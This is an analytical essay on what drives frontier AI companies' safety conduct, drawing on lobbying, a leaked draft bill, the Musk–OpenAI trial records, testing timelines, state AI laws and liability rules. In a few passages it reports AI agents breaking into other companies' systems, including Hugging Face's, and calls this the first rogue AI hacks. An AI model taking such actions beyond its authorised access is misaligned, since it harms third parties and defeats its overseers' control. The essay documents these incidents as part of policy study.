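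A 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues shows how this can happen. They gave pairs of people the same file on a road accident and asked them to guess what a judge would award the injured man. People told before reading that they would argue for him guessed about $18,500 more than those told they would argue against him. When people learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $7,000. The researchers paid participants for accurate guesses, so they had no reason to pretend.

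Company leaders read new evidence knowing which side they are on. Altman wrote in March 2015 that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Someone who fears AI and believes he is one of the good guys will sincerely favor rules that help his own company.

### Positions on actual bills

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the Senate a year earlier that the government should license powerful models. Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, including less power for the state to act before any harm had occurred, and then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

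Amodei says he has mixed feelings because rules written too early miss the real dangers. In his experience with Anthropic's own safety policy, requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the effort. Two years later he wanted the government to be able to block models before release. By then there was more evidence of danger, but Anthropic could also better afford to comply, so either fear or self-interest could explain the change.

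Anthropic took a greater political risk in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* described the company's lobbying against the measure, which put it at odds with the Trump administration while most technology firms were seeking the administration's favor. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

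Anthropic supported SB 53, California's transparency law. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. A draft presidential order blamed such laws on "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic also disagreed with other large technology companies over a bill that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

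OpenAI's actions have matched its statements less closely. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company was pushing for mandatory national requirements and supporting state laws that strengthen safety, according to ABC News. Yet OpenAI also fought state audit requirements, as Bores complained. If OpenAI wanted a common rule, it would have less reason to fight audits that its rivals would also face, unless it wanted one national rule instead of many state ones.

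### Money in elections

Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns shares in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

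People at the two companies have therefore funded opposing sides, even though both chief executives endorsed pacing. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations don't prove what OpenAI wants. But they fit an account that Alexander repeats from the New Yorker. In 2017, Page Hedley, an OpenAI ethics adviser, proposed a coalition of labs to prevent an arms race. Hedley remembers Brockman repeatedly asking how the company would raise more money and win.

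Anthropic's $20 million donation is evidence that it wanted regulation, but not that it would sacrifice much for it, because the donation was only about half a day's revenue at the time.

### The leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) finds it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) gives the level of danger at which the draft would let the government act. The draft also differs from what Amodei had asked for in June.

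| | Amodei's June essay | The draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Who tests models** | A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorizes and inspects | Private evaluators that certify themselves |
| **Who can block a model** | The government, in light of the evaluators' findings | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| **How dangerous the model must be** | An unacceptable risk in any of four areas | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
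| **State laws** | Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass three of them | Federal law would override state laws that govern frontier AI, including those three |

The draft would require a court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but Nathan Calvin complained that it didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. He also thought the override of state law would probably make it harder for a court to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the think tank LawAI, expected self-certified auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, much as New York's garages competed to pass cars. Hashim thought the draft's provisions on security and automated research were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

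Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft was a starting point and left out some of what the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply. Cimino said the danger threshold came from California law, and that some members of Congress won't vote for any safety bill that leaves state powers untouched. He promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported the promised revision.

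Mowshowitz argued that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it would accept, and that Anthropic's bill put the company's business interests first. He thinks the government should be able to take a dangerous model down immediately and let the company challenge the order in court afterwards.

The draft bill is the best available evidence that self-interest shaped Anthropic's proposals, but it doesn't support Sacks's accusation that Anthropic wanted rules so strict that only Anthropic could follow them. Safety advocates attacked the bill for being too easy on everyone. Self-certified evaluators and a high bar for blocking models would do little to keep competitors out. They would protect Anthropic from the government, which had already forced two of its models offline and tried to drive it out of defense work. A company that sincerely feared AI might also want a judge to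 review the actions of an administration that had punished it. But it would have less reason to override state laws without replacing them with something stronger.

In November Amodei published principles for legislation that included speed limits on self-improving AI, which the draft had lacked. Cimino had already said that Anthropic was still working out how to turn the pacing ideas into law, so the company may have been working on the principles before the leak. The criticism may also have persuaded the company to ask for more.

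### What a refusal to slow down would prove

On the night of Amodei's September essay, Berkowitz reports, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, writing that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The challenge is fair, but a refusal would be weak evidence of their motives, because a frightened company that expected its rivals to race ahead might refuse for the same reason as a cynical one. The modest steps Anthropic has since taken alone don't settle its motives either, because both kinds of company might accept a short delay.

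A joint slowdown could appeal even to companies that saw no danger in AI. If every competitor trained new models less often, each could spend less on computing power without losing customers, much as members of a cartel profit by limiting output together. This is one reason competition law makes such agreements difficult.

Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and would report safety incidents and broken commitments. This plan is harder to explain as an attempt to save money or look responsible, because a company with only those motives would have little reason to invite such scrutiny unless it expected the evaluators to be friendly. Critics already suspect METR of being friendly to Anthropic, because of what Olson describes as its financial and personal ties to the company.

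## What evidence would separate market incentives from other causes?

To separate market incentives from other causes, we need situations in which the explanations predict different behavior, such as a change of leader, a sudden new rival or a new source of money. Frontier companies have been through several of these, but none was a clean experiment.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

There are very few frontier companies to compare. If two out of four had mission guardians, those two would turn out to be the most careful one time in six by chance, even if guardians made no difference. With three out of six, this would happen one time in twenty. The companies also differ in age, customers and founders, so even a perfect match wouldn't show that the guardians were the cause.

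The causes also influence each other. A founder who expects superintelligence soon will look for investors and hire staff who agree, and will warn officials not to let China build it first. An outsider could then find signs of investor pressure, company culture and rivalry between states, although all three began with one person's belief.

Many of the important decisions are secret. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not whether a safety team persuaded managers to delay the release or whether managers cancelled tests.

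The structural explanation can also be adjusted to fit almost anything a company does, and no evidence could count against it when it is used that way. Cutting corners can be explained as seeking revenue, and turning revenue down as investing in reputation. A company that gives up so much that it falls behind is no longer a frontier company, so it drops out of the comparison.

Supporters of the market explanation should therefore say in advance what would change their minds. One such result would be a new leader slowing a company down a lot while its rivals, customers and funding stayed the same. The slowdown would have to look bad for business when the leader chose it, even if it later helped the company. Supporters could set a threshold, such as a six-month delay to the company's best model or the loss of a tenth of its annual revenue. Delays are better evidence than budgets, because a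 safety team can use 5% of a company's computing power without delaying any release. If the company kept this up for years and stayed at the frontier, that would also be evidence against the selection argument.

Smaller acts can also be evidence, but only if one explanation made them more likely than another did. Suppose we start out thinking incentives and conviction are equally likely explanations, and that conviction made Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms three times as likely as incentives did (an invented figure). We should then be 75% confident that conviction caused the refusal. If both explanations made Anthropic's 14-day wait about equally likely, the wait should barely change our view.

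### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | A leader is replaced | A rival catches up | Funding changes | A common rule arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Market incentives** | Little change | The company hurries | It slows if the new money is patient, and hurries if the money depends on growth | It slows down, and supports the rule if its rivals must obey too |
| **Leaders' beliefs** | The pace follows the new leader's views | It hurries if its leader distrusts that rival | Little change unless the money runs out | Leaders who fear AI welcome the rule, and others look for ways around it |
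| **Rivalry between states** | Little change | It hurries more if the rival is foreign | Government money and contracts matter most | The government weakens the rule unless foreign rivals accept it too |
| **Culture** | Slow change, as the staff changes | It depends on what the staff value | Slow change, through hiring | It obeys, but old habits survive wherever the rule is vague |
| **Scientific uncertainty** | Little change, unless the new leader reads the evidence differently | Little change, unless the rival's model reveals a new danger | Little change, unless the money pays for better tests | It obeys, but goes further only if it learns something alarming |

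A change of leader is the best way to separate the effect of market incentives from that of the leader's beliefs. It can't separate market incentives from rivalry between states, because both would outlast the leader. To separate those two, we could check whether an American company hurries as much when another American company catches up as when a Chinese one does.

The scientific uncertainty explanation mostly predicts how companies will respond to new evidence of danger, rather than to a common limit on their pace. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their agents broke into other companies' systems, as this explanation predicts. By late 2026, no common rule limited the pace of every frontier company, so the predictions in the last column had not been tested.

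### Five days without Altman

OpenAI changed leaders in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman. Emmett Shear, the second of two interim chief executives, had said in September that AI development should slow from a speed of 10 to a 1 or 2. He held the job for only a few days before Altman returned, too short a time to change any model's schedule.

The board also hadn't set out to test a slower pace. Ilya Sutskever testified in 2026 that, while he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he had written the directors a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Fortune, 2026). Tasha McCauley, one of those directors, described "a toxic culture of lying" (The Ringer, 2026). If Shear had stayed and OpenAI had slowed down, we would have had to ask whether his views or the company's recovery from a crisis had caused the slowdown.

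Sutskever later signed the letter asking for Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. His reversal points to a general problem with this test. Staff and investors can prevent a change of leader that they expect to be damaging, so the successors who last may be the ones who change little about the company.

### The DeepSeek shock

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that rivaled the best American ones at reasoning. Its app reached the top of Apple's download chart, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #47*. The American companies had the same leaders, staff and owners as the week before. If they suddenly began to test their models less, competition would be the first explanation to consider.

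OpenAI did respond to DeepSeek's model, with Altman promising that "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. That April the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine OpenAI's new o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarizes the report and names Meta, Google and xAI as the competitors OpenAI wanted to keep up with. Windows Central also names DeepSeek.

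But OpenAI was already hurrying before R1 came out, so DeepSeek can't have caused that earlier rush. In spring 2024, OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks so that GPT-4o could launch in May, according to a Washington Post story in the Sun Journal. The team squeezed those tests into one week, and OpenAI invited staff to the launch party before testing began, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

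The figures may also measure different things. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 outside experts who tried to provoke harmful behavior from the model between early March and late June 2024. So GPT-4o's testing lasted one week or almost four months, depending on which tests we count, and some of it came after the launch. The drop from six months to a few days may come from comparing all the tests of one model with only some of the tests of another. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its testing faster.

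DeepSeek had a clearer effect on what OpenAI chose to release. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported that within two weeks of R1's release, Altman said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models and needed a new strategy. OpenAI postponed two open-weight models that July to run more safety tests, then released them in August. Competition seems to have pushed OpenAI into a new kind of release without stopping it from taking extra time to test.

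Other companies reacted in different ways. That spring Google was late with its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Anthropic tightened its safeguards against biological weapons. Neither company had published comparable testing times from before the shock, so we can't tell whether either sped up its testing.

Testers have remained under pressure. In July 2026, some told Axios that they were getting days with a model instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). A long decline in testing time is more consistent with steady competition than with a single shock, but the tests had also become much more expensive to run.

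Even a sudden drop in testing right after DeepSeek released R1 would have had two possible explanations, commercial competition and rivalry with China, because DeepSeek is a Chinese competitor. To separate them, we would need a similar shock from an American company. We would also need each developer to publish when testers received the final version of a model, how long they tested it and when the model went on sale.

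### Before and after Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, which changed its funding while its leaders and rivals stayed the same. If investors push companies to hurry, Anthropic's conduct should gradually worsen in ways outsiders can record.

| What to track | Possible sign of investor pressure | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Time that outside evaluators get with each new model | It shrinks | Better automated tests |
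| The 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | Anthropic shortens or drops it | The wait turns out to be useless, or a law replaces it |
| The safety policy | Anthropic loosens a requirement shortly before a big release | New evidence that a danger is smaller |
| Risk Reports | They come late or leave out more | Anthropic has more secrets worth stealing |
| Safety researchers who resign | More of them leave | They can sell their shares and no longer need the job |
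| Lobbying | Anthropic opposes limits that would also bind its rivals | The bill is badly written |

Some of these things were changing before the listing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic had grown from a group of safety researchers to more than 5,000 employees. Former staff and others who knew the company told her that it had at times struggled to keep its culture. Prominent safety advocates had already broken with Anthropic, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices on the day of the listing. If the culture continues to weaken in 2027, growth could be as much a cause as shareholders.

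Comparing Anthropic with another company can remove the effects of some of these trends. Google DeepMind is a good comparison because its parent company has had public shareholders since 2004. Suppose evaluators' time with a new model falls from 30 days to 20 at Anthropic and from 30 to 23 at Google DeepMind (invented numbers). Seven of the ten days lost at Anthropic would match an industry-wide trend, so its listing could explain at most about three. OpenAI would be a worse comparison because it expects to sell shares too, and its managers may already be trying to please future buyers.

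In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), the economist Shai Bernstein used a better design to study ordinary technology firms. He compared firms that went public with firms that filed to do so but withdrew, often because the stock market happened to fall just after they filed, so chance decided many of the cases. Going public reduced the quality of a firm's own inventions by roughly 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them, and many inventors left. Researchers may therefore leave Anthropic for the same reasons that inventors leave other newly listed firms, even if its attitude to safety hasn't changed. There are too few frontier companies to repeat Bernstein's study with them.

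The listing date is also a poor dividing line. Anthropic could have started trying to please investors long before it sold them shares, and it dropped its promise to pause nine months before the listing. If a comparison began in October 2026, its baseline would already include any such changes. A better starting point is 2023, when the company first published its safety policy.

If Anthropic behaves the same after the listing, that won't rule out investor influence either. The new shareholders have too few votes to overrule the founders, and the sale raised so much cash that Anthropic needs their goodwill less for a while. The test will be more informative if growth slows, the share price falls and the company needs to raise money again.

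### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He later sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. The case went to trial in 2026 and made public years of emails, meeting notes and entries from Brockman's journal. We can see from these records which reasons the founders gave each other in private.

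OpenAI's founders wanted to race before they had investors or customers. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection on the forum LessWrong). A month later, he proposed giving researchers a financial reward "uncorrelated to what they build", to reduce conflicts of interest. He was trying to keep money from distorting the work, but he still wanted to develop AI first.

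This is good evidence that beliefs started the race, although Altman was trying to recruit Musk, who was known to fear Google's control of AI. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) also says that Altman and Musk founded OpenAI largely to develop AGI before Google.

OpenAI's need for money became urgent in 2017, after its system beat a leading professional at the video game Dota 2. The founders concluded that further progress would take enormous computers. OpenAI has written that they expected to need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. Musk agreed, writing in a 2018 email, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it", as quoted by O'Brien in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026). Altman testified at the trial that only a for-profit structure could raise enough, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

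The agreement about money supports the structural explanation. These men distrusted each other and fought over who would be in charge, yet nearly all of them came to think that a charity funded by donations couldn't compete. A different chief executive would probably have reached the same conclusion.

Brockman was also thinking about his own fortune. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he wrote "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" in September 2017 and thought two months later that it would be nice "to be making the billions". Personal ambition is an incentive, but it isn't quite the one in the structural explanation. Someone less interested in money could have taken Brockman's place and would still have faced the same bill for computers.

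The founders would need more money, but they still had a choice about how to get it. Musk wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, which might have paid for the research. Brockman and Sutskever preferred even the nonprofit to a merger, according to notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), and they had told Musk that they feared an "AGI dictatorship". The founders also weren't short of money yet, but were planning for a race that they expected to become far more expensive. In notes from November 2017, Brockman wrote that they would need at most $150 million for the next year and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster".

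Testimony about later years revealed less about motives. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, former employee Rosie Campbell testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India before that board had evaluated it. She didn't think the model was very dangerous, and she conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's. Commercial pressure could explain both incidents, but a leader's dishonesty could explain the one Murati described at least as well.

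Each side also chose the extracts that helped its case. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's line "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" as a sign of concealment. OpenAI published the surrounding notes and said Brockman was explaining why he couldn't accept Musk's terms, since he might later have to break his word. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed his claims. The jury therefore didn't settle which reading was right.

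Most of the revealing documents also come from only one company and date from before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had few customers to lose. They are better evidence of why OpenAI joined the race than of why it stays in it. People can also deceive themselves in a journal.

*Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Musk said in July 2026 that the founding of OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had sped up the race he hoped to slow. In both cases, people founded a company because they didn't trust the existing leader, and this added to the competition every company faced.

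### A company without products

Sutskever, one of OpenAI's leading scientists, left the company in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with two partners the next month. They said they would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and that their business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. His move is close to the reverse of replacing a leader, because the person stayed the same while the kind of funding behind his work changed.

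Sutskever's new company behaved differently. It had released no product by late 2025, so it had no launch dates to meet or users to keep. The structural explanation predicts this difference, but Sutskever had also chosen investors who would accept a slow release. His beliefs may have produced both the patient funding and the delay.

Avoiding customers didn't remove competition either. The founders also promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025, then hired away its chief executive, Daniel Gross. In an interview that November, Sutskever said he might release something sooner than planned if superintelligence took longer to build, or because the world would benefit from powerful AI being in use.

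Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by then. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are roughly 300 times as large. A company that small can show that some investors will pay for research without sales, but not that they would fund it at the frontier. It also publishes very little, so outsiders can't tell whether it has been careful or has not yet built anything dangerous.

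### Chinese developers

China's government has more say over its AI companies than the US government has over American ones. Chinese companies must register public chatbots with regulators and pass tests before launch, many of which cover political content. The government can also put its own aims ahead of a company's speed. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that technical problems with the Huawei chips delayed the model. A company interested only in keeping up with competitors would have had little reason to take that risk.

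DeepSeek is a useful test of investor pressure because a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for its early work. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and also ran the fund, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but American restrictions on chips were. DeepSeek still moved fast and gave its models away, and the Future of Life Institute graded its safety practices F. A company can therefore move fast with few visible precautions without pressure from outside investors. Competition may have mattered, since DeepSeek had many Chinese rivals and was trying to catch up with American ones.

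Other Chinese developers face commercial pressures as well as state direction. Alibaba has public shareholders, and so does Z.ai, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The institute graded both above xAI and Mistral, so the grades don't divide neatly by economic system. Chinese companies may also have political reasons to publish less about dangers, which would lower their grades.

A comparison between China and the United States can't isolate the effect of markets, because the two countries differ in law, access to chips and distance from the frontier, and both have competing companies. The Soviet Union comes closer to a case without markets. It ran a secret biological weapons program after signing a treaty that banned such weapons, and in 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Rivalry between states was enough to produce dangerous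 work without investors or customers, although a secret weapons program is a poor guide to how a public AI laboratory would behave.

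## Which laws would make care pay?

Customers and investors rarely punish a company for harming strangers, so most of the incentive to protect strangers has to come from the law. A legal penalty, like the loss of a good reputation, deters a company only if its size, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. The fines in the first American laws on frontier AI are tiny by that test.

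### Eight minutes of revenue

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Anthropic took in about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum first fine equals roughly eight minutes of its revenue. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 had fines ten times as large, but the maximum first fine would still have equaled less than an hour and a half of revenue.

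Suppose Anthropic could add 1% to one month's revenue, or $56 million, by breaking the law to release a model early (an invented figure that ignores costs). If the state had a 20% chance of finding out, the expected cost of a $1 million fine would be $200,000. The fine would have to exceed $280 million for its expected cost to be greater than the gain.

A violation costs more than the fine, though. A company that breaks its own published safety rules gives useful evidence to anyone who later sues it for negligence, and a listed company may also face shareholder suits. Cautious business customers may switch to a competitor. The chance of getting caught may also rise. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November.

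But Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the state's public records law won't apply to companies' incident reports. Secrecy may make companies more candid with the state, and it keeps attackers from learning about weaknesses, but customers can't react to accidents they don't hear about.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, the maximum would be about $2 billion. Even that may be small compared with the value of a lead, since by Gan's figure a month's delay alone would cost a lab about 2.5% of its value, or $35 billion for Anthropic at its offer price. A company that believed this would rather pay the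 fine than wait. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which should matter more than the fine because it would take away the gain from releasing early.

### What the laws require

| | Applies from | Main duties | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | None |
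| **New York's RAISE Act** | January 2027 | Register with the state, publish a framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
| **Illinois's SB 315** | January 2027 | Similar to the other two states | A yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| **EU AI Act** | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | The Commission can test a model itself |

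The laws in California and New York cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Both reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, a threshold California set to spare smaller companies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The threshold also means that Safe Superintelligence, which had no products to sell in 2025, could train a frontier model without having to publish a safety framework.

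A company can't escape these laws by moving its offices, because New York and the EU both cover models that companies build elsewhere but offer in their markets. It can still keep a product out of a market. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU and blamed unclear rules, but continued to develop it. Laws that apply only when a company sells something therefore do little about risks from models it uses internally. SB 53 goes a little further by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

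Another objection is that lawmakers will write the wrong standards into law. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that governments should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 53 takes this approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, explains that under the law, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check what they say. The report suggests that this evidence could help lawmakers write better rules later.

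California may still be slow to update SB 53. Earlier drafts let the attorney general revise the law's definitions, but the final version leaves that to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The laws' modest demands also helped them pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another think tank, finds that bills that mirrored existing industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. Because the laws mostly require what many companies were already doing, they are a weak test of whether regulation can change conduct. They could still stop a company from quietly dropping a practice, and they also bind companies that lag behind the rest.

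Congress may override state AI laws before their effects are known. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would set aside state laws on the development of AI models for three years, though nobody had formally introduced it by early December (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). A single national law would be cheaper to follow than many state laws, and it could be stricter. But a company that expects its duties under state law to disappear has less reason to hire people and build systems to meet them.

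### Paper and practice

SB 53 could make companies keep their promises more faithfully, but it could also lead them to promise less, because they would then have fewer promises to break.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of companies' safety frameworks. Three-quarters of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for instance, used to give doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The revised version, in which the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, referred only to "historical rates".

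Zhu also checked whether companies told readers about such changes. SB 53 requires large developers to justify a significant revision within 30 days, but not to list what they changed. In their own accounts of revisions finished before the law took effect, companies did not clearly identify 60% of significant changes. For revisions finished afterwards, the figure was 67%. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78% to 72%. With three revisions before the law and five after, neither difference means much. Zhu used AI models for much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently.

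These figures describe only documents, and a company could weaken its framework while testing its models more thoroughly. Clear cases in which SB 53 made a company delay a model or test it for longer are hard to find. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards didn't apply. Vague promises make violations hard to prove as well as to notice.

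The law also didn't cover the most alarming incident of its first year, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. California said the incident fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed his stricter bill, SB 1047. New York's definition of a critical incident also links loss of control to death or injury, so a similar break-in might not count there either.

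Direct orders have changed companies' conduct much faster. In June, a Commerce Department order issued on national security grounds made Anthropic take two models offline.

### Raising the chance of detection

SB 53 gives California no systematic way to check whether companies comply. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intent", but that safety requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

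Audits are the obvious remedy, but an auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to be lenient, as did the garages and rating agencies that competed for customers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues had auditors assigned at random to some factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited began to pollute less.

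This is some of the best evidence that better checks can change conduct as well as paperwork. It also suggests that Illinois's audits will achieve more if the companies don't choose their own auditors. Frontier AI is harder to audit than pollution because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe.

California may go further than Illinois. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports on a bill that would station independent auditors inside the companies. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) reports that SB 27, introduced the same week, would set minimum spending on safety and security, among other limits. Auditors inside a company could see its unreleased models. A spending minimum would be easier to evade, since companies could relabel ordinary product work as safety work.

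Employees see things inside a company that outsiders can't. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how frauds at large American companies came to light. In health care, where a whistleblower can receive a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that rewards lead employees to report what they know.

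SB 53 forbids retaliation against some whistleblowers but offers no reward. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the group the law protects. Its special protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may have to rely on older, more general laws. Frontier researchers may also own shares worth millions of dollars, and speaking out could lower the value of those shares even if nobody fires them.

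Better detection won't help much while fines stay small. If whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 30%, the expected cost of a $1 million fine would rise from $100,000 to $300,000. For a $2 billion fine, it would rise from $200 million to $600 million.

### Making companies pay for harm

Liability has an advantage over a fixed fine because the payment grows with the harm. American courts mostly use two liability rules. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm its activity causes, even if it was careful.

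Judges often explain reasonable care with a formula named after Learned Hand, an American judge. Under this formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million accident. The expected harm is $5 million, so a company that skips the safeguard is negligent. Strict liability leads to the same choice, because a company that has to pay for every accident would rather spend $2 million than face an expected loss of $5 million.

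Negligence and strict liability lead to different results when courts can't tell which precautions were missing. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that AI's complexity can stop victims from proving negligence even when somebody probably made a mistake. Product liability, though called strict, has the same problem because it has drifted toward negligence. Anyone who claims a product's design was defective usually has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. The article considers genuine strict liability a viable option for AI.

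*Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that an AI system's own risk assessments could supply the probabilities and losses for Hand's formula. A developer's risk reports could serve the same purpose. This would encourage companies to act on the dangers they find, but it would also discourage them from looking for dangers unless the law required it.

Competition also weakens negligence law. Courts often compare a company's precautions with those of the rest of its industry, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. If every frontier company tests its models for a week, a week may count as reasonable care. Under strict liability, a company is liable even if it took the same precautions as its competitors. It must also pay for harm that occurs despite every sensible precaution, so it might release fewer risky models.

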